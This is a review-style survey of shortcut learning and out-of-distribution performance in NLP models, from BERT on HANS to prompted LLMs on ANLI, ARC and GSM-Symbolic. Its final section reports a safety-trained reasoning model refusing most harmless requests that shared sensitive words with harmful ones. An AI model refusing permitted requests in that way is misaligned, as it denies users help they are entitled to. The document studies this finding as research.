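They suggest that the models in the second and third patterns learn shortcuts first and the task later. This fits the order in which BERT learned MNLI, but they did not test whether the models stopped using shortcuts at the turning point. Their example of the V is also weak evidence. Its OOD test is Adversarial NLI, and all the scores lie between about 28% and 38%, where guessing would give about 33%. Part of the V may arise because the test's creators selected examples that earlier models got wrong.

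### What a straight line says about shortcuts

A straight line relating ID and OOD scores is some evidence against the idea that models differ mainly in their use of shortcuts. If some models scored well on SQuAD because of shortcuts and others because they read better, models with the same ID score should have very different OOD scores. On HANS, BERT models with nearly identical MNLI scores did get very different results. But when Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with different random seeds, its average robustness hardly changed. The shortcuts a particular run learns may therefore matter less for ordinary changes of source in question answering than for HANS, although the comparison involves different tasks and models.

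But the line could also appear if every model used the same shortcut. For example, three models might correctly answer 85%, 90% and 95% of the examples that fit a shortcut, and 20%, 30% and 40% of those that contradict it. If 5% of the ID test and half of the OOD test contradict the shortcut, the models score 81.75%, 87% and 92.25% ID and 52.5%, 60% and 67.5% OOD. These points lie exactly on a line, although all three models rely heavily on the shortcut. If the two groups were easy and hard examples instead, the scores would also form a line if accuracy on both rose together.

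The results for prompted models suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model something specific to SQuAD. For some GPT models, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD score but reduced effective robustness. The models may have learned shortcuts from the extra examples. They may also have learned harmless conventions, such as how many words SQuAD's annotators usually included in an answer, which would raise the ID score more than the OOD score.

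Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, object that the way researchers choose models can hide other patterns. They found real datasets on which higher OOD accuracy required lower ID accuracy. On such datasets, a study that keeps only the version of each model with the best ID score will miss the versions with the best OOD scores. Yang and colleagues chose their models this way. Tu and colleagues did too, although BERT's scores on HANS and PAWS kept rising after its ID accuracy had levelled off.

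The NLP benchmarks also contain a few inverse relationships between ID and OOD performance. In *GLUE-X*, models trained on MRPC tended to do worse OOD if they did better ID, although an appendix describes that relationship as extremely weak. In BOSS, models that did better on ordinary online comments did worse on AdvCivil, a set of comments altered by an automatic attack. Yuan and colleagues think the better models relied more on cues that the attack removed. This is plausible, but the attack targeted a model directly, so AdvCivil is not an ordinary change of source.

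BOSS also tests an ensemble debiasing method from Clark and colleagues, which lowered accuracy on eight of the nine OOD datasets for sentiment, toxicity and NLI. Accuracy on Amazon reviews also fell, from 90.9% to 50.7%. The method seems to have damaged the model in general, so we can learn little from this result about whether shortcuts were the problem. The four other methods in the comparison, which were not aimed at a known shortcut, brought no consistent improvement.

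### Do OOD tests detect shortcuts at all?

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, compared two rankings of ten question-answering models, all trained on SQuAD. The first ranked the models by accuracy on an out-of-distribution dataset, and the second by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question or an answer of a typical length.

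To measure a model's reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation set into questions that the shortcut can solve and questions that it cannot. They calculated how much lower the model's accuracy was on the second part, as a percentage of its accuracy on the first. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they agree on none.

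They also trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts. In the table, a higher τ means a dataset is better at identifying which models rely less on shortcuts.

| Dataset | τ when used as a test | Average reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
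| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Ten models form 45 pairs. A τ of 0.81 means the two rankings order about 41 of those pairs the same way, and a τ of 0.09 means about 25, hardly more than chance. SearchQA and Natural Questions were therefore much less useful for detecting shortcuts than SQuAD's own validation set. The model that scored best on NewsQA or Natural Questions could rely on shortcuts 23% more than the least reliant model.

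Even a high τ does not show that shortcuts caused the OOD errors. Some of the ten models are better than others, and a better model may generalize more widely and rely less on shortcuts. This would also explain why the ordinary ID test predicted OOD performance quite well.

Štefánik and colleagues conclude that datasets often share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. When the training and test datasets share a shortcut, a model can rely on it and still show only a small drop. This may happen in *GLUE-X*, where SNLI is one of the OOD tests for MNLI and contains many of the same cues.

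Question difficulty may explain part of the fivefold difference. The questions that a shortcut cannot solve may also be harder, and a model trained on search results might struggle with hard Wikipedia questions for reasons other than reliance on the shortcut.

Their results allow a rough comparison of shortcut effects with the OOD drop. ELECTRA-large, the least reliant on shortcuts of the ten models, scored 89.3% on SQuAD and averaged 46.1% on the five OOD datasets, a relative fall of 48%. Its accuracy was 11% lower on questions that the answer-length shortcut could not solve, and between 0.2% and 5% lower for each of the other four shortcuts. BERT-base, the most reliant, fell by 60% on the OOD datasets, and its largest shortcut effect was 17%.

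Adding the five effects gives 18% for ELECTRA-large and 36% for BERT-base. Both totals are smaller than the OOD drop, even though adding the effects probably counts some questions more than once. This suggests that the absence of these five shortcuts cannot explain the whole drop. But the calculation leaves out shortcuts that nobody has identified. It also assumes that a shortcut only stops helping, whereas in some OOD text it may lead the model to a wrong answer, as Jia and Liang's distracting sentences do. The reliance figures are also cautious estimates, designed to give the smallest difference that the data supports.

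### Other causes of a drop

New vocabulary and topics may also explain some of the drop. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the training and test sets of each task and found that scores fell more when the distance was larger. Scores also didn't drop on new Wikipedia questions, which fits this explanation. But in BOSS's sentiment data, T5-large did worst on DynaSent, the second most similar candidate dataset to Amazon reviews. Similarity of content is therefore not enough to predict the drop, at least when people have written examples to fool a model.

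A second cause is a difference in annotation rules or format, as with the English exam questions in *GLUE-X*. Another example comes from BOSS, where gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 score on NewsQA was 50.4 when the solved examples in its prompt came from SQuAD and 56.6 when they came from NewsQA. A few examples can show a model how long an answer should be or what style of question to expect, but they are unlikely to teach it to read news stories. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formats also explain why SearchQA and Natural Questions detect shortcuts so poorly. SearchQA's passages, for instance, contain markers between search results.

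Label shares can also change between training and test data. On ContractNLI, which applies NLI to legal contracts, two models that had no fine-tuning for BOSS both scored 46.29%. They probably gave the same answer every time, which would mean that one label makes up 46% of the test. A model fine-tuned on MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common, scored 37.1%, less than if it had always given that label. Some of its errors could come from learning MNLI's label shares, although contracts are also an unfamiliar kind of text.

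A drop caused by a change in label shares can look like a shortcut failure. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (Elangovan, He and colleagues, 2023) examines a version of BERT used to recognise when a scientific abstract reports that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). On the test set, 62.5% of the protein pairs it identified were correct. When experts checked 30 of its confident predictions on other abstracts, only 6 (20%) were correct.

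They suspect that the BERT model relied on surface patterns, such as how close together the protein names appear. To test this, they trained a simple model to imitate BERT's predictions from such patterns. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 on the test set and 0.85 on the new abstracts, while a simple model trained on the correct labels reached only 0.55. They found no comparable pattern in a second biomedical dataset, about chemicals and proteins. They acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that relying on surface patterns caused the errors.

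Label shares offer another explanation. The test set had 44 true pairs and 308 false ones. The model accepted 24 pairs, of which 15 were true, so it found 34% of the true pairs and wrongly accepted 2.9% of the false ones. Suppose that these two rates stayed the same but only 2.1% of the pairs in the new abstracts were true, instead of 12.5%. The share of accepted pairs that were correct would then be

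$$\frac{0.021 \times 0.341}{0.021 \times 0.341 + 0.979 \times 0.029} \approx 0.20$$

This is the same fall to 20%, with no change in how the model treats either kind of pair. The experts checked only confident predictions, which should be more accurate than average, so the true share might have to be even lower than 2.1%. We cannot tell how much of the fall the surface patterns caused without knowing that share.

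### Can the drop be divided among its causes?

Methods for dividing a drop in performance do exist, but they divide it according to what changed in the data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a standard division into two parts. Let ℓ be the model's loss on an example, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be its expected loss on a given input under the old and new relations between input and label. If E₀ and E₁ are averages over the old and new data, then

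$$E_1[\ell]-E_0[\ell] = \big(E_1[Z_0]-E_0[Z_0]\big) + E_1[Z_1-Z_0]$$

The first part is the effect of different inputs, and the second is the effect of different labels for the same inputs. The method looks for subgroups in which either part is large. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) instead divides each part among individual variables. The paper compares this approach to one that economists have used since 1973 to explain differences between groups.

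These two parts do not correspond to shortcuts and hard examples. New annotation rules mostly affect the second part. Harder examples and examples that contradict a shortcut can both fall entirely within the first part, as they did in the invented cases when the input was the full text. Like the method of Cai and colleagues, the calculation shows where the data changed but not why the model does badly there.

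Even if researchers could change shortcuts and hardness separately, there might be no unique way to divide the drop between them. Suppose that reversing a shortcut lowers a model's score by 6 points, making the sentences harder lowers it by 4, and doing both lowers it by 14. The shortcut then accounts for 6 of the 14 points if it changes first and 10 if it changes second, and hardness accounts for the rest. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles this with Shapley values, which average over all possible orders and here would give 8 points to the shortcut and 6 to hardness. The paper applies the method to changes in parts of the data distribution, but the same rule would work for any causes that researchers can switch on and off. It is a fair way to share the 4 points beyond the sum of the separate drops, but those points exist only because the two causes act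 together, as they seem to do in PAWS.

None of these NLP studies divides its OOD drop between shortcuts and hard examples, so they don't show what percentage either one explains. One reason may be that different researchers study the two problems. In their 2023 survey, Li and colleagues describe dataset bias and generalization to new domains as separate lines of research that lack an integrated discussion.

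Clark and colleagues' experiment with added numbers comes closest to isolating one cause. To do the same for a natural change of source, researchers would need two training sets that differ only in the shortcut. Filtering or rebalancing a dataset also changes how hard and how varied the examples are, so it does not produce such a pair.

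## Do large language models still take shortcuts?

BERT learned NLI from one labelled dataset, so researchers could look for patterns it might have picked up there and build tests where those patterns didn't hold. A large language model (LLM) usually gets its task in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, and answers without further training. Few developers publish the text their models learned from, so researchers often can't tell whether a test is out-of-distribution.

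A model's training text may even include the test examples. HANS and PAWS, for example, have been public since 2019. Some developers also use benchmark data in instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions. In one experiment, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested Flan-T5-11B, which had already been trained on data for all but one of the test's tasks.

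Many researchers therefore make a controlled change to a test and compare the scores before and after. They change the numbers in a problem, remove words, hide the question, or write new items after the model's training has ended. They can do this without knowing the training distribution, but they have to check that the change hasn't also made the items harder.

### Did larger models solve the older tests?

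Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets common in robustness research. For 14 pairs of training set and OOD test, at least one model scored above 90% ID and lost no more than three points OOD. They consider these pairs too easy to be useful. The OOD tests that MNLI models handled well included SNLI, which shares many of MNLI's cues.

Results on challenge sets were mixed. Among models that scored at least 85% ID, the best reached 98.9% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, but only 70.3% on the subsequence part and 71.2% on the constituent part. The best score on the Quora part of PAWS was 50.9%. On the three rounds of ANLI, the best scores were 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6%.

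Larger models also did better on CheckList, a collection of small tests of basic skills such as handling synonyms and negation, but the gains levelled off. Every model trained on QQP scored above 89% on QQP itself, yet none reached 95% on even half of the 53 CheckList tests for that task. Better training data may help more than size. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the newer NLI dataset WANLI, had no large drop on any part of HANS, though it scored only 78.3% ID, which left less room for a drop.

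Some of the tests were faulty. Automatic attacks edit a text until a model changes its answer, on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check edited MNLI examples. For three of five attacks, it judged that about 40% of the examples now had a different correct label. GPT-4 was wrong in an estimated 10% to 20% of cases, but many of the supposed failures were still probably correct answers.

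### Prompted models on HANS

Prompted models do much better than BERT on HANS. In 2025, *When Does Meaning Backfire?* reported 82% for GPT-4o without examples in the prompt, compared with 52% for BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI. In 2026, *UNMASK* reported a similar average for BERT-base, 52.4%, but only 1.4% on the subsequence pairs where the heuristic fails.

Adding a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87%, but lowered its MNLI score from 91% to 75%. The description made small differences between sentences more obvious, and GPT-4o then rejected true entailments too.

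*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports separate scores for the two halves of HANS. The table lists accuracy on the half where the heuristic gives the right answer, then on the half where it gives the wrong one. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for an analysis before the answer.

| Model and prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
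| GPT-4, no examples | 96.7% / 100.0% | 95.8% / 73.5% | 96.7% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 94.0% / 100.0% | 98.0% / 61.3% | 96.0% / 94.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 66.9% / 40.7% | 61.6% / 53.8% | 77.8% / 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B, three examples | 100.0% / 3.6% | 99.8% / 3.1% | 99.6% / 1.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, step by step | 74.4% / 69.7% | 69.6% / 44.7% | 72.0% / 25.3% |

GPT-4 handled the lexical overlap pairs well but still made many of the errors that the subsequence heuristic predicts. If it had memorised HANS, we would expect similar scores on all three parts, since they come from the same public dataset. Reasoning step by step improved results on the constituent pairs but worsened them on the subsequence pairs. The shortcut can also appear in a model's written reasoning. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrote that "The professor recommended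 the bankers" restated the same idea.

The researchers conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts unless they reason first. The evidence is weak. GPT-4 did far better than any Llama 2 model, and the three sizes of Llama 2 scored between 40.0% and 42.2% on the lexical overlap pairs where the heuristic fails.

GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI pairs fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses. They treat the drop as evidence of a negation shortcut, since adding a true statement should not change the label. But a strict reader could object that the premise doesn't mention colours. One of the added phrases, "and history never change", also isn't a logical truth.

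### Shortcuts in the examples

The examples in a prompt can also introduce shortcuts. Researchers can test for this by adding a meaningless sign to every example with one label, then adding it to a new item with a different label. In 2023, Tang and colleagues tested planted letters and signs on GPT-2 and OPT, two older families of models. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues consider such cues too artificial and used three ordinary MNLI examples instead.

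These examples made Llama 2 70B answer "entailment" to nearly everything in HANS. Its average score on the lexical overlap part hardly changed, from 53.8% to 51.8%, so the examples mainly changed which answer it preferred. The model may have learned from them that high overlap means entailment, but it may also have preferred "entailment" because that label was more common among the three random examples. GPT-4's scores changed much less, and its score on the constituent pairs where the heuristic fails rose from 80.0% to 92.0%.

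### Familiar facts and plausible conclusions

Pre-training can produce shortcuts unrelated to how crowd workers wrote a dataset. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* that LLMs have an attestation bias, meaning that they often accept a hypothesis because it is familiar as a fact, regardless of the premise.

The researchers started with pairs such as "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas", and replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one. The new premise, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not entail the hypothesis, so the correct answer is "no entailment". They also asked each model separately whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. When a model had called the hypothesis true, it was more likely to answer "entailment" wrongly: 1.9 times as likely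 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 times for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 times for PaLM-540B. The researchers found that 9.6% of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, which adds some noise to these figures.

The same models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the premise's verb phrase was rarer than the hypothesis's. Relative frequency is often a useful cue, because specific words are rarer than the general words they entail, as with "sprint" and "run". LLaMA and PaLM had only pre-training, so neither bias requires fine-tuning on NLI data. Fine-tuning can still make the frequency bias worse. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that NLI datasets contain the same frequency pattern, and that models fine-tuned on them did poorly on pairs that contradict it.

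A related error is to accept an argument because its conclusion is plausible. People do this too, as *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) points out. A 2026 competition tested for it with 960 syllogisms, balanced so that valid and invalid arguments had believable conclusions equally often. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the organisers scored systems by

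$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+CE)}$$

where CE, the content effect, measures how much believability changes a system's accuracy. With a CE of 1, a system loses about 41% of its score, so a small bias costs more than a few wrong answers.

Reasoning before answering seems to reduce these errors, but not for every model. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models with questions about plausible and implausible sentences that had clauses inside other clauses. At the sixth level of complexity, extended thinking raised Claude's accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones. This suggests that Claude relied less on plausibility when it reasoned. Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences.

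On the hard questions, by contrast, plausibility made almost no difference. Without thinking, Claude scored 18.0% on plausible sentences and 15.6% on implausible ones, and with thinking it scored 58.8% and 60.8%. A plausibility shortcut therefore can't explain most of these errors. The sentences were probably too complex for the model.

Two results from August 2026 suggest that newer models still have similar problems. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence weakens it, as when we learn that a bird is a penguin and stop assuming that it flies. Models showed a statistically significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. With about 10,000 answers per model, even a small bias could be significant. But several models correctly said that the evidence weakened the conclusion and still answered that it followed. Turning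 on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode suppressed the bias.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (2026) tested ten models on reporting what someone believes, even when the belief is false. Instructing the models to check the facts lowered their accuracy on false beliefs. Forbidding fact-checking raised every model's accuracy when the question used the word "believe". Checking facts is useful in most tasks, but here it led to wrong answers. Only the instruction changed, so this is stronger evidence that fact-checking caused the errors than a correlation would be.

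### Answering without the question

A modern version of the hypothesis-only test gives a model the answer choices of a multiple-choice item without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this with four LLMs and three datasets in *Artifacts or Abduction*. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer, by up to 33 points. The researchers found no evidence that memorisation alone explained this.

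Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the choices-only test with 12 newer models. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the school science questions in ARC correctly from the choices alone. Most ARC questions have four choices, so guessing would give about 25%. Reasoning before answering significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and dataset when models saw both the question and the choices, but in only 15 when they saw just the choices. Without the question, more reasoning effort improved GPT-5 Mini's accuracy only slightly.

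The researchers then read 180 pieces of written reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Qwen3 model. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

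One ARC item asked which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle demonstrates an exothermic reaction. Shown only the choices, Gemini chose the engine because everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the bottle, which was wrong. That item clearly contained a shortcut, but a model that works out the missing question is using a skill that goes beyond the test.

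Written reasoning is limited evidence of how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers found that some features inside the network work like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and 60, while others calculate. But when they asked how it had found the answer, the explanation the model generated was that it had added the digits and carried the one. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked that the reasoning matched the chosen answers and mentioned planted cues, such as duplicate choices. They treat these checks only as soft evidence, and they can't rule out that the models had trained on some of the questions.

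The choices-only score also doesn't show how a model answers when it has the question. On ARC and MMLU, accuracy was much higher with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about the same with and without the question when they answered directly. The gap was wider when the models reasoned before answering, so the question seems to have mattered more in that case.

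### Memorised items or shortcuts?

Scores on ANLI have risen substantially. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026) reports averages over its three rounds of 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, neither of which was fine-tuned on ANLI for the study. A RoBERTa-large model trained on ANLI averaged 56.1%. The new models may have overcome many of the earlier models' weaknesses, or they may have been trained on the test examples.

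The researchers studied this by removing words. If a model still labels a pair correctly after every noun has gone, it may have memorised the pair or be using cues in the words that remain. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps,

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}$$

where s is accuracy before or after the change and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MNLI and had an R of 63 without nouns, so it still got about 68% right.

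They also had to correct for a change in which answers the model preferred. When the nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs. Its raw accuracy gives an R of 22, but subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest gives an R of 49.

The middle columns of the table show R without nouns on MNLI and ANLI. The last two columns show R on new items that none of the models could have trained on.

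| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New items, MNLI style | New items, no known cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

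Every model that answered directly kept much more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI, whatever its size. Grok 4.7, which always reasons first, was almost equally robust on both. This is one model tested on 400 items per task, so other reasoning models may behave differently.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the gap. OLMo's pre-training text is public, so the researchers searched an earlier version of it for 13-word sequences from each benchmark. They found the premises of over 70% of the pairs in ANLI's first two rounds, but only 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared. When they compared the pairs whose premises they had found with the rest, only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the differences went in both directions. We would expect about 4 by chance. However, the search could find only exact copies, and for most of the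 other models there was no text to search.

The new items are a more direct test. Two LLMs outside the experiment wrote hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences published after 1 September 2026. They were told either to follow MNLI's instructions or to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The researchers kept only items on which volunteers agreed with the intended label. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the items written to avoid cues. The models can't have memorised the items, because they were new.

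R averages 61 on the MNLI-style items and 48 on the others, so most of the models' performance without nouns didn't depend on the known cues. The models may have used other cues, or drawn reasonable conclusions from the remaining verbs and adjectives. The two sets also differ in other ways, including hypothesis length, and most items had only one annotator.

When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed, and the models did better on the items without known cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take this as a sign that the shortcuts depend on small words such as "not". But deleting "not" changes a sentence's meaning, so even a model that understood negation perfectly would do worse. We therefore can't tell from the reversal whether the models were using shortcuts or reading the sentences normally.

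A hypothesis-only test avoids this problem. Models tested this way kept 26% to 51% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, so cues in the hypotheses do influence prompted models. On BioASQ, a biomedical question set, models kept 64% to 89% of it without the evidence they were supposed to read. The questions contained no cues that a simple classifier could use, so the models probably knew many of the answers already.

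All eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the complete new items without known cues. They can evidently do this kind of inference without the best-known shortcuts, at least on fairly easy sentences.

### Mathematics problems with changed numbers

*GSM-Symbolic*, a well-known test of memorised patterns, uses school mathematics. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 LLMs, found lower scores on the new versions, and took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. They also tried adding irrelevant clauses to the problems.

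Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of those models again. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent problems, so they used a statistical model that gives each template i its own difficulty uᵢ:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{correct}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v + \beta_2\gamma + u_i$$

Here v is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. A problem with the numbers 12, 5 and 200 has a γ of 4.1, and changing them to 48, 25 and 900 raises it to 6.0. If β₁ is negative, the model does worse on new versions of the same problem.

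Without the γ term, the change in accuracy was significant for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also had larger numbers than the originals, and once the researchers accounted for this, the effect was no longer significant for 4 of the 8. These models may have struggled with the harder arithmetic rather than relied on memorised wording. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which also points to arithmetic. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except learned patterns.

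This is a good reason to doubt the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 templates, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. Długosz and colleagues also left out the irrelevant clauses, so their criticism doesn't extend to those. All their models are open, have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from the original study, so we can't use them to judge the reasoning models of 2026.

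*Opening the Black Box*, a survey from January 2026, gives a more pessimistic account of multi-step reasoning. It cites an experiment in which performance fell by a factor of almost three after researchers removed questions that models could answer through a direct association. The experiment tested reasoning inside the network, without written steps, and the remaining questions may also have been harder.

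Generated problems can help separate these causes. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gave seven open reasoning models sets of logical conditions and asked whether all the conditions in a set could be true together. The researchers could change the size of the essential part and the number of irrelevant conditions separately. A model that answered "yes" also had to give values that satisfied every condition, because some models got misleadingly high scores by answering "yes" too often.

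### Shortcuts from post-training

Developers usually train a model further after pre-training, for example to reason better or to refuse harmful requests. This training can introduce shortcuts, much as fine-tuning on MNLI did. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, after safety training with GRPO. The researchers wrote a harmless counterpart to each of 150 harmful requests using the same sensitive words, for example by asking how to defend against an attack. The model refused 98.67% of the harmful requests and 94.67% of the harmless ones, so it was probably reacting to the sensitive words. An ID test of only harmful requests would not have revealed this.

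Reinforcement learning can also reduce performance on changed mathematics problems. Pennino et al. (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, found that standard GRPO training lowered a model's accuracy on a harder version of GSM-Symbolic from 58.8% to 20.1% when the prompt contained one example. The drop was much smaller with a reward that accounted for answer length, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning always makes models less robust.

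The training method in *DeShortcut-Align* lowered refusals of the harmless requests to 32.67%, while the model still refused 98.00% of the harmful ones. This resembles adding minority examples to an NLI dataset, because the model has to learn that a sensitive word doesn't always mean a harmful request. But the researchers wrote the harmless test requests with a procedure that their training method also uses. As with BERT and the HANS templates, the improvement may be smaller on requests written differently.
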